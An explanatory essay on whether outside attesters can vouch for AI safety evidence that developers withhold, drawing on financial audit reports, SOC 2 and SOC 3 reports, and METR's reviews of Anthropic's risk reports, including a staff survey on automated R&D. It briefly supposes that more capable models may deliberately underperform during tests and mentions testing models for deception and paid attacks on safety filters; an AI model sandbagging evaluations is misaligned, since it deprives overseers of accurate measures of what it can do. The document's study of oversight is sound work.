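# Third-party attestation as a substitute for publishing withheld AI safety evidence

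## Why safety evidence is withheld and who can vouch for it

In AI safety, an attestation is a public statement by an outside party that it has examined evidence for someone else's claim and reached a stated conclusion about it. Financial auditors do this for company accounts when they read records that most shareholders never see and publish an opinion. AI developers have begun to invite similar reviews because they publish safety claims about their models while keeping some of the evidence confidential. Everyone else must either trust those claims or rely on someone who has seen the confidential evidence.

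Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards against the use of its Claude models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons met a standard it had set for itself. Anthropic published a redacted version. The internal version has more detail on proprietary matters, information that could "enable threat actors" and analyses that Anthropic had not finished.

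Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes safeguards that include classifiers, which are automatic filters that run during a conversation. Anthropic tests these partly by paying outsiders to find ways past them. A full record of those attempts, including the ones that came close, would be the most persuasive evidence that a filter works, but it would also be very useful to an attacker.

A later disclosure shows that safety can depend heavily on facts that only someone with inside access can check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The figures come from Anthropic's own later risk report. An outsider with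 access to the company's systems could determine whether a filter covers all the traffic, provided somebody thought to ask.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers withhold safety evidence because it could help people misuse a model, could weaken the company's security, or has commercial value. These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy.

Some safety evidence would help a reader build a weapon or defeat a safeguard, and nobody can recall it after publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers already withhold details of their CBRN threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed. Vetted biosecurity experts, government scientists and evaluators under contract can still read such material safely. A bare conclusion, such as "the filter held up well enough", usually reveals little of the dangerous detail.

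Details of a developer's security should be shared with a smaller group. A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters. Few people, even among the developer's own staff, need to know exactly how the weights are guarded. But a developer can describe the protection in outline, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an overview of weight security and a section on notable controls. The report's table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". This is a redaction in the strict sense, because the removal is marked and readers know that something is missing. A developer can also withhold evidence without mentioning it, which leaves readers unaware that there is anything to ask about.

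Commercial secrecy is the weakest reason for withholding safety evidence from the public, because its purpose is to keep the material from competitors. In its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text where disclosure was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Only the commercial reason involves weighing secrecy against public benefit, so under Anthropic's own rule, it should disclose a trade secret when the public would benefit enough. Someone has to judge when that is, and Anthropic committed to asking its internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

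Companies can guard commercial secrets as closely as dangerous ones. In November 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about redactions in an outside assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, and declined to give it to the committee. The risk of accelerating other developers is also a safety reason for secrecy, at least for those who think the field is moving too fast, but it does not explain why a parliamentary committee could not read the material in confidence.

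### The documents in question

Most of these claims reach the public in a system card or a risk report. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the developer's tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer assesses the catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its February 2026 report covered the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally, and gave a verdict for each category of risk. Anthropic judged the risk from the production of known types of chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel types to be low, with substantial uncertainty.

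A verdict like that rests on many separate findings. A safety case organizes them into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It might claim that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone develop a biological weapon, then list the test results that support the claim, the assumptions that connect the results to it, and the conditions under which it holds. If the developer withholds a test result, the reader can still follow the argument but can no longer tell whether one of its premises is true. The damage is therefore easier to see than in a looser document, and an outside attester has a more definite job because it can name the premise it checked.

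### What counts as an attestation

An attestation involves three parties. The developer makes a claim specific enough to be true or false. The attester, which played no part in making the claim, examines the evidence and states a conclusion under its own name. The public, including legislators, insurers, customers and ordinary readers, relies on that conclusion without seeing all the evidence.

Much outside work on AI models lacks one of these elements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes confirming a developer's work from testing a model by methods of the assessor's own choosing. Suppose a developer has tested whether its model can help with the steps that experts consider the main obstacles to making a biological weapon. To confirm that work, an assessor checks whether the questions measure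 those steps, whether the results are reproducible, and whether the developer's conclusion follows from them. An assessor testing independently uses a different method, such as attacking the model's safeguards. Independent testing can catch problems that the developer's method would miss, but it produces a new finding about the model, and the developer's claim may rest on evidence that the tester never examined. An attester can also run tests, as long as it then explains what the results imply for the developer's claim.

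Certification is based on a general standard. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* includes certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The certificate shows customers that the way the company governs its AI work meets the standard's requirements, but it doesn't show whether a particular filter stops a particular kind of misuse.

Consultation is the easiest of these to mistake for an attestation, because the developer's publication often names the outsider. Developers bring in specialists to design a test or to add staff during a busy period, and the specialists may never give a view on the final safety claim. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic thanks the technical teams of two government institutes for their help. This is the developer's account of the work, and an attestation would require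 the institutes to publish a conclusion themselves.

### Who does the vouching

Commercial firms have the longest experience of giving opinions for a fee. Some, such as Schellman, already sell cybersecurity assurance and are extending it to AI, while others are large consultancies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

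Specialist research organisations know the models better than most commercial firms do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and in October 2025 it worked from both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive their users and developers. SecureBio focuses on biological risks. These groups are small compared with accounting or consulting firms, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

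Government institutes are the last group that can vouch for withheld evidence. The main ones, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. A government body has an advantage when the evidence involves classified knowledge, as evidence about weapons often does. But it also answers to ministers, who may have their own reasons to want a model released or held back.

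Independence is a problem for all of these evaluators, but money makes it most visible in the commercial firms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set the condition that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it. A consultancy will have to explain how it meets that condition if it builds its evaluation practice in partnership with the developer it is going to evaluate and also earns money by helping clients deploy AI. When the update appeared, Anthropic and other companies had already signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai has a commercial interest in it as the head of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

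### Whether the public should rely on it

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for attestation. They hold that publication alone cannot produce well-founded trust in the most advanced AI companies, even if those companies disclose generously, because many of the relevant details should stay confidential and the published ones need expert interpretation. Readers can rarely tell from a published test score exactly how the test was run, or whether the company softened an unwelcome result. Brundage and colleagues also expect the public record to become less informative over time. Developers may run their most dangerous systems only in-house. Systems made of many interacting models will be harder to understand from their outputs, and more capable systems may deliberately underperform during tests.

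They propose audits by experts who have deep access to confidential information and publish their conclusions. Each audit would be assigned one of four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence it warrants. They note that companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts and hired hackers access to their networks under strict terms. Shared audits would also mean that each hospital or ministry that wants to use a model doesn't have to investigate it alone.

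Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so the paper partly argues for their own line of work. The argument about confidentiality does not depend on who makes it, but it shows only that someone outside the company should examine the evidence. Whether others should believe that person depends on competence and independence that the authors say still have to be built.

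Critics can reply that a claim nobody else can check is no longer part of science or public argument. The best current example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted the parliamentary inquiry. METR was examining a question about the company rather than vouching for a finished safety claim, but its readers were in the same position as the readers of an attestation. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts would be most useful for evidence of this kind, since they might have weighed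 it differently. White accepted in the letter to Parliament that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off.

Open criticism can raise questions that a single attester may not. After Anthropic published its finding on chemical and biological risk for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, by outside researchers, questioned whether the tests were up to date. The newest automated test they knew of for whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers dated from a system card of May 2026. Anyone could read their criticism and answer it. But they also urged Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments, presumably because they could learn only so much from the published material.

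The strength of the critics' objection depends on why the developer withheld the evidence. If publishing it would help an attacker, the realistic alternative to an attestation is the developer's unsupported word, and a competent outsider improves on that. If the redactions protect a commercial lead, the developer could publish but prefers to keep its advantage. An attestation can then do harm by giving the company a respectable way to withhold evidence that public pressure might otherwise have brought out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns of a similar outcome for the whole field, in which a badly designed assessment system protects AI companies more than people. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence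 it could and could not discuss. From these disclosures, a reader can see roughly which parts of the argument rely on withheld evidence, and a committee chair can tell what to ask for.

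## How financial auditors vouch for records the public cannot see

METR had to negotiate what it could disclose about Anthropic's redactions, and drew up its own table to show them. The auditor of a public company has less to negotiate, because a standard form of report already exists. For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates their auditors, sets this form. Many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sometimes with national changes. The UK's version is the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 700*, and its newest revision applies to financial years that start on or after 15 December 2026.

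A listed company publishes its financial statements, which are a balance sheet, statements of income and cash flows, and explanatory notes. The ledgers, invoices, contracts and bank records behind them stay private, partly because publishing them would show competitors what each customer pays. Calder Instruments, an invented company, sells $400 million of laboratory equipment a year and reports a pre-tax profit of $40 million. It owns assets of $300 million, and its customers owe it $90 million. A shareholder can read these totals but has no way to check them.

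### The parts of an audit report

Calder's managers supply the records and answer the auditor's questions, but the auditor addresses its report to the shareholders, who own the company, and to the board of directors, which supervises the managers for the shareholders. PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires an opinion without reservations to be addressed this way.

The auditor's report begins with the opinion, which names the company, each statement the auditor examined, and the date or period each one covers, so an investor can see what the audit covered. Calder's annual report might also contain a letter from the chief executive and a forecast of next year's orders, but the auditor gives no opinion on either. If a company mixes extra, unaudited figures with the audited ones, IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 700 (Revised)* requires the auditor to ask for a clearer separation. If management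 refuses, the auditor must identify the unaudited figures in the audit report.

The auditor then gives its opinion that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under a named set of accounting rules. The IAASB also accepts "give a true and fair view" as an equivalent phrase. This opinion means that the auditor has compared the statements with the accounting rules and found no difference large enough to matter. Calder may still be badly run or a poor investment.

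The report then gives the basis for the opinion. The auditor names the auditing standards it followed and states that it assessed where serious errors were likely, examined evidence "on a test basis" and evaluated the main estimates. "On a test basis" means that the auditor checked a selection, so an investor cannot assume that anyone looked at all of Calder's invoices. A US auditor also states that it is registered with the PCAOB and must be independent of the company. *Narrow Scope Amendments to ISA 700 (Revised) and ISA 260 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2023) adjusted the international form of the report after the accountants' ethics code began requiring firms to disclose when they had applied the independence rules for public interest entities, which include listed companies.

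The report also states that management is responsible for the statements and the auditor for its opinion on them. In the international form of the report, the auditor also explains that fraud is harder to detect than honest error because it may involve forgery or collusion. The auditor adds that it studied the company's internal controls only to design its tests, unless it has a separate duty to give an opinion on them. Investors therefore know not to treat a clean opinion on the accounts as an opinion on the controls.

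The audit firm ends the report with its signature, its location and the date. In the US, it also gives the year it began auditing the company, so investors can ask whether the relationship has become too close. For listed companies, the IAASB requires the report to name the partner in charge, except in rare cases where this would create a significant threat to their security. The auditor may not date the report before it has enough evidence for its opinion. If Calder's financial year ends on 31 December and the auditor signs on 3 March, the opinion rests on evidence gathered up to 3 March and gives an investor who reads it in June no assurance about anything that happened in April.

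### Reasonable and limited assurance

A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which the IAASB describes as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. An outside reviewer can also give limited assurance, which takes less work and provides less confidence. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines both levels for claims other than past financial results, such as a company's report on its sustainability or its compliance with a law. An attester could use the same standard for a safety claim about an AI model.

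A reviewer giving reasonable assurance reduces the risk of accepting a materially wrong claim to an acceptably low level, while one giving limited assurance accepts a higher risk. The IAASB divides this risk into the chance that a serious error arises, the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and the chance that the reviewer's procedures miss it too.

Auditing textbooks often multiply these chances. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a material error in Calder's sales figures before any checks, and a 40% chance that Calder's controls would miss it. If the auditor's tests have a 10% chance of missing such an error, the risk that one goes undetected is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. With lighter tests that have a 50% chance of missing it, the risk is 10%. Auditors rarely have real percentages, and the IAASB treats the assessment as a matter of judgement. But the auditor can directly change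 only the last factor, so a company with poor controls needs more thorough tests to reach the same confidence.

Reasonable assurance can take much more work than limited assurance. To give reasonable assurance about the $90 million that customers owe Calder, its auditor might write to a sample of customers, match invoices with delivery records and test the controls over billing. For limited assurance, it might question the finance staff, compare quarterly totals and ask about anything unusual.

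Readers can tell the level of assurance from the wording of the conclusion. With reasonable assurance, the reviewer states that the company prepared the information in line with the criteria in all material respects, while with limited assurance, the reviewer states only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest otherwise. Because a reviewer could truthfully make the second statement after very little work, the IAASB requires enough work to raise readers' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount. Limited assurance can range from just above this low minimum to just below reasonable assurance. The reviewer must also summarise its procedures, and without this summary readers cannot tell how much to rely on the conclusion.

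The IAASB adds that readers need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would harm them more, and that sometimes only reasonable assurance is enough. Claims about catastrophic risk seem to require it. But a reviewer can give reasonable assurance only if there is strong enough evidence, which may not exist yet for some claims about what a model could help an attacker do.

### Materiality in figures

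Under the IAASB's definition, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' economic decisions. Auditors usually turn this into a figure before they start. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $2 million of Calder's $40 million. They plan their tests around a lower threshold, perhaps 75% of that figure, or $1.5 million, to leave room for errors they don't find.

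Suppose the auditor checks $15 million of the $90 million that customers owe and finds it overstated by $100,000. If the sample is typical, the whole $90 million is overstated by about six times as much, or $600,000. A stock count then shows another $700,000 of overstatement, and the auditor also finds a supplier's bill for $900,000 that Calder never recorded. All three errors inflate profit, so together they overstate it by about $2.2 million. None is material alone, but Calder has to correct at least some of them to get a clean opinion.

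A fixed percentage can still miss an important error. PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which covers opinions with reservations, warns that materiality does not depend entirely on size. If Calder's bank could demand early repayment of a large loan when annual profit fell below $39.8 million, an error of $300,000 would hide a breach of the loan terms, and investors would want to know about it.

An AI attester would have to rely almost entirely on this kind of judgement, because a safety claim has no total from which to calculate 5%, and one successful attack on a filter may matter more than a thousand failed ones.

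### The four possible outcomes

An auditor gives an unqualified opinion when it has enough evidence and finds no material error. Otherwise it issues a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer of opinion. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the choice depends on whether the auditor found a material error or lacked the evidence to rule one out, and on whether the problem is pervasive. A pervasive problem extends beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the financial statements, or concerns a disclosure fundamental to understanding them.

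If Calder records the missing supplier's bill, the remaining errors come to $1.3 million and the auditor can give an unqualified opinion. If the auditor has substantial doubt about Calder's survival, it must add a paragraph about it, but the opinion stays unqualified as long as the accounts describe the trouble properly. In the same way, an AI attester could endorse a risk report whose conclusion is that a model is dangerous.

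Now suppose Calder values an obsolete product line at $6 million and refuses to write it off, although the auditor considers it worthless. Calder should have reported a profit of $34 million. The error is three times the materiality threshold, but it concerns one group of products, so the auditor could judge it material but not pervasive. The auditor would then give a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for" the effects of this valuation, and explain the problem and its size. The PCAOB does not allow the auditor to write "subject to" instead, because it considers that phrase too weak.

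Missing evidence can also lead to a qualified opinion. Calder might own an $8 million stake in a foreign distributor but be unable to obtain audited accounts for it. The auditor does not know whether the figure is wrong, so its exception covers any adjustments the evidence might have shown to be necessary. The PCAOB does not let the auditor word the exception as being for "the limitation on the scope of our audit". Investors need to know which numbers are in doubt, and they would learn from that wording only that the auditor had difficulty obtaining evidence.

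Auditors issue an adverse opinion when they find that the accounts as a whole are not fair. Calder might get one if it left out a subsidiary whose inclusion would add $120 million of debt and turn its $40 million profit into a $15 million loss. Such an error would affect most of the statements, and listing exceptions would not be enough to correct them.

In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion because it lacks enough evidence. Suppose Calder's managers refuse to let the auditor contact customers or see bank records. The IAASB tells the auditor to ask the managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor should raise it with those who oversee the company and look for other evidence. If it still cannot rule out material and pervasive errors, it should resign where the law allows, and otherwise disclaim. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor ordinarily disclaims when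 a client significantly restricts the audit. Its report should also leave out the tests it completed and any favourable view of individual items, since these could distract readers from the disclaimer.

A company can withhold its ledgers from shareholders and still receive a clean audit opinion, but not if it withholds them from the auditor. Similarly, an AI developer can redact a test result from its public report without weakening the attester's conclusion, provided the attester has seen the result. If the developer also withholds it from the attester, the attester has to qualify its conclusion or decline to give one, unless other evidence can make up for the missing result.

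Accounting rules also limit what a company can withhold from the public by specifying what its financial statements must disclose. If Calder omits a material disclosure that the rules require, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion. The auditor should also publish the missing information in its own report where practicable, although the IAASB makes an exception where the law forbids this. METR, by contrast, could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence but could not supply it.

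### Hard judgements described in public

An audit opinion alone does not show investors which parts of the audit were difficult. PCAOB's *The Auditor's Report on an Audit of Financial Statements* (2017) introduced a requirement that auditors describe critical audit matters. On its *Auditor Reporting* page, the board calls this the most significant change to the auditor's report in over 70 years. The IAASB similarly requires auditors of listed companies to describe what it calls key audit matters.

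In the US, a matter is critical if the auditor discussed it, or should have discussed it, with the board's audit committee, if it relates to material accounts or disclosures, and if it involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. Suppose Calder has set aside $12 million for warranty repairs on an instrument it has sold for only eight months. The auditor would identify this estimate, explain that there is little repair history to base it on, and refer readers to the relevant part of the accounts. It would also describe how it tested the estimate, which might include comparing Calder's past forecasts with actual repairs and asking an engineer to review the test data. Investors would still not see the data, but they would know that the $12 million is uncertain and how the auditor had tested it.

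The PCAOB tries to stop auditors from using their descriptions of critical audit matters to protect themselves. An auditor may not write anything that seems to reduce its responsibility. If a problem calls for a qualified opinion, the auditor must give one, even if it also describes the problem as a critical audit matter. The auditor usually need not reveal unpublished facts about the company, but it may do so when it could not otherwise explain the matter or its own work.

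The IAASB lets an auditor omit a key audit matter if the law forbids disclosure or, in extremely rare cases, if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the public benefit. Anthropic weighs public benefit in a similar way when it redacts commercial secrets, but it is deciding about its own document, whereas an auditor is an outsider to the company being audited.

The evidence that investors learn from these passages is mixed. UT Austin's *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016) describes an experiment, run before the passages were required, in which investors, analysts and attorneys read mock audit reports with and without them. Participants had less confidence in an area the auditor had called critical, but their confidence in the financial statements overall did not change, which is roughly what the PCAOB wanted. Participants also held the auditor less responsible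 if an error later appeared in a flagged area, so auditors may benefit from flagging more than they need to.

Studies of actual reports found little effect on share prices. *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* (Burke et al., 2023) found that the passages gave the market no new information on average, though there was limited early evidence of a negative reaction when a matter was unexpected. The PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) also found no average response among investors. Yet 80% of the investors who read the passages told the board they used them to identify important reporting risks.

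These results are compatible because prices respond to news, and a professional investor may already know that Calder's warranty estimate is uncertain but still find the auditor's account useful. The interviews in *"Standard KAMs", "Canary KAMs" and "Naughty KAMs"* support this reading. Experienced investors at asset management firms did not care directly about the number of key audit matters or their broad type, and the paper argues that most earlier statistical studies oversimplified how investors use them. The Center for Audit Quality's *Unveiling the Value of Critical Audit Matters (CAMs) for Investors* (2024) reports that institutional investors regularly use the passages in their decisions, although the Center represents the audit profession and has an interest in that finding. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*, reports that the PCAOB's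 own investor advisers, however, wanted better passages and considered the UK's superior.

The effect most relevant to AI may be on the companies. Burke and colleagues found significant changes in the footnotes that the auditors' passages referred to, which suggests that managers rewrite their disclosures when they expect scrutiny. An AI developer might likewise explain a weak part of its safety argument more fully if it knew the attester would describe that part.

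### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

Unlike some AI safety evidence, company accounts would rarely help anyone do serious physical harm, so security audits are a closer parallel. Customers of a cloud provider want to know whether its defences work, but a full description of them could help an intruder. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) offers two System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports for this situation, SOC 2 and SOC 3.

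The SOC 2 report is the detailed one, and its "type 2" version covers how controls worked over a period. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists what this version contains. The provider describes its system and asserts in writing that its controls were well designed and effective. The auditor gives an opinion on these claims, then describes its tests and their results. The auditor judges the controls against published AICPA criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

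According to the Journal of Accountancy, a SOC 3 report contains management's assertion, a short description of the system and the auditor's report. The audit firm Schellman says the report leaves out the auditor's tests and their results. AICPA's *SOC 3* page says anyone can distribute the report freely because it is less detailed.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues a SOC 2 report and a SOC 3 summary twice a year, each covering the previous twelve months. The accounting firm Ernst & Young performs the audits. According to AWS's *SOC* page, readers must accept a non-disclosure agreement to see the SOC 2 report, while anyone can read the SOC 3 summary, which includes the auditor's opinion. Both are meant to give readers an independent assessment of AWS's controls, but the SOC 3 summary does this "without disclosing AWS internal information".

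The public SOC 3 report omits some details that a careful reader would want. Suppose an auditor checks whether a provider cancelled the accounts of 40 departed employees on time, and finds two that stayed open for a week. If other controls limited the danger, the auditor might still give an unqualified opinion. A customer with the SOC 2 report could see the two failures and ask about them, but a reader of the SOC 3 report would see only the opinion.

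Readers can also overlook the limits of what the auditor examined. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024) covers Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers use AI models from Amazon and other companies. But AWS states in its description of Bedrock that the controls in the report do not include the models. Someone who read only the list of covered services could wrongly conclude that an auditor had vouched for the models.

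AI developers already use SOC 2 reports for their ordinary business. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* gives authenticated users a SOC 2 report on security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, covering July 2025 to June 2026. Readers who obtain OpenAI's material through Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page must first accept binding confidentiality terms. The report helps a business decide whether to trust OpenAI with its data, but none of these categories covers whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

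The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports partly for secrecy and partly because readers need to know enough about the provider's system to interpret the results. OneTrust (2025), a software company, labels its report "Proprietary & Confidential" and limits its use to management, customers and others with sufficient knowledge of its services. A label alone cannot keep a document secret. In a comment on draft US audit rules, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) pointed out that auditors' reports can spread widely despite any restrictions they contain. If a report contained dangerous biological details, readers would need to view it in a secure room or under equally strict controls.

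An AI attester could still copy the arrangement by giving a full report to vetted scientists, government officials and perhaps insurers, and publishing a report that contains its opinion. Readers of the full report could notice if the published opinion was more favourable than the tests justified, and object. The public loses that check when only the attester and the developer see the full report.

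### What stands behind the opinion

Investors have never met Calder's auditor and cannot repeat its work, so they rely partly on institutions that existed before the audit began. AI safety has no equivalent, or only a voluntary one, for most of these institutions.

| What supports the opinion | Company audits | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting standards | Shared rules for what a company reports and how it measures it | Lacks a shared equivalent; developers largely set their own standards |
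| Auditing standards | Detailed rules for the work and the wording | Has a general standard in ISAE 3000, but lacks agreed methods for testing safety claims |
| Licensing and independence | Compulsory registration and independence rules | Lacks an equivalent licence; relies mostly on contracts and voluntary pledges |
| Liability | Lawsuits and professional penalties for careless work | Ordinary law may apply, but lacks an established regime |
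| Working papers and inspection | Files that a regulator can open | Lacks a comparable inspector |

The missing accounting standards may be the hardest to replace. Two competent auditors with the same ledgers should arrive at similar figures for Calder's profit because the rules define what counts as a sale or a cost. Customer satisfaction, an example the IAASB uses, has no single rule. One company could measure it by the number of complaints it resolved, another by the number of customers who bought again within three months. Both measures could be accurate and give opposite impressions. An AI developer that claims a filter is "effective" can also choose how to measure that, and if it chooses an easy measure, an attester can confirm the claim without helping the public much.

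Who may give an opinion depends on licensing. The IAASB allows competent people who are not accountants to use its assurance standard ISAE 3000, so METR or a biosecurity group could in principle use it. But they would have to follow ethical and quality control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants, and a small research group might find the quality control harder than the scientific work.

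Liability gives auditors a financial reason to be careful. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought newly issued shares can in some cases sue the auditor over misleading accounts in the offering documents. But in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the UK House of Lords held that an auditor of a public company's annual accounts owed no duty of care to people who relied on those accounts to buy shares. It is unclear whether a member of the public could recover anything from an AI attester that made a careless statement, particularly if the attester's only contract was with the developer.

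An auditor's working papers record its tests, evidence and reasoning. For engagements under ISAE 3000, the IAASB requires a file that an experienced reviewer with no earlier connection to the work could understand. If evidence conflicts with the final conclusion on an important matter, the file must show how the auditor dealt with it. Once the file is complete, nobody may delete anything until its retention period ends, and anyone who adds to it must record when and why.

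These files allow a second check without publication. The US law that created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, gave its inspectors access to auditors' working papers and provided for yearly inspections of the largest firms. An inspector can find that an auditor did too little work without making Calder's invoices public. When the House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's assessment, no comparable inspector could examine METR's file and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supported its conclusions.

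## Deciding exactly what is being vouched for

Accounting and auditing standards settle most of what a company auditor's opinion covers, but an AI attester has to decide this case by case. A sentence such as "we reviewed the report and agree with it" could mean several things. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready even for case-by-case attestation. Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check.

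Suppose a developer has a filter meant to stop its model from helping with biological weapons, and publishes this sentence: "Outside testers attacked the filter 200 times and got past it twice, so the risk of misuse is very low." An attester who endorsed the sentence might be endorsing any of five claims.

- The published summary matches the evidence. To check this, the attester needs the test logs but not much expertise. It might find that the testers made 230 attacks and that the developer dropped 30 of them because the filter had crashed.
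- The evidence supports the conclusion. Two failures in 200 attacks is a rate of 1%. If every attack has the same independent chance of success, someone who keeps trying has an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts. The figures could be accurate and still not show that the risk is very low.
- The conclusion is true. The risk might be very low anyway, because the model knows too little biology to be useful. The developer would then be right for a reason it never gave.
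- The developer followed its own procedure. If its safety policy required 500 attacks before release, it broke the policy, even if the model is harmless. Another developer could follow a lax policy to the letter and release a dangerous model.
- The omissions are justified. The developer has good reason to leave out the wording of the two successful attacks. It has no such reason to leave out that both came from the only professionals among the testers.

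METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain real cases in which one of these claims held and another failed.

### The staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) was very low. The worry is that a model able to do research without people could speed up work on dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic concentrated on AI research, the field it understands best, and argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this.

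Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for the tests to show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

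Employees had to choose the same answer whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%. Even if everyone chose it, the chance could be anywhere between 0% and 50%, a range far too wide to support "very low". METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting staff write in any percentage.

METR rated the small number of respondents as only a minor issue. If Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all had chosen the lowest answer, "below 50%", up to about 17% of staff might still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but even a thousand such answers would not show how far below 50% the respondents meant.

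The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a stricter safety level in its policy, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter well, whatever the wording. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work.

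Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible, according to figures from Anthropic's system card that METR quoted in an earlier review. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. Anthropic also followed up with only these five, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction.

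Anthropic then wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed saying instead, more accurately, that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Those 15 were the 11 who had chosen the lowest answer from the start and four who had changed their minds.

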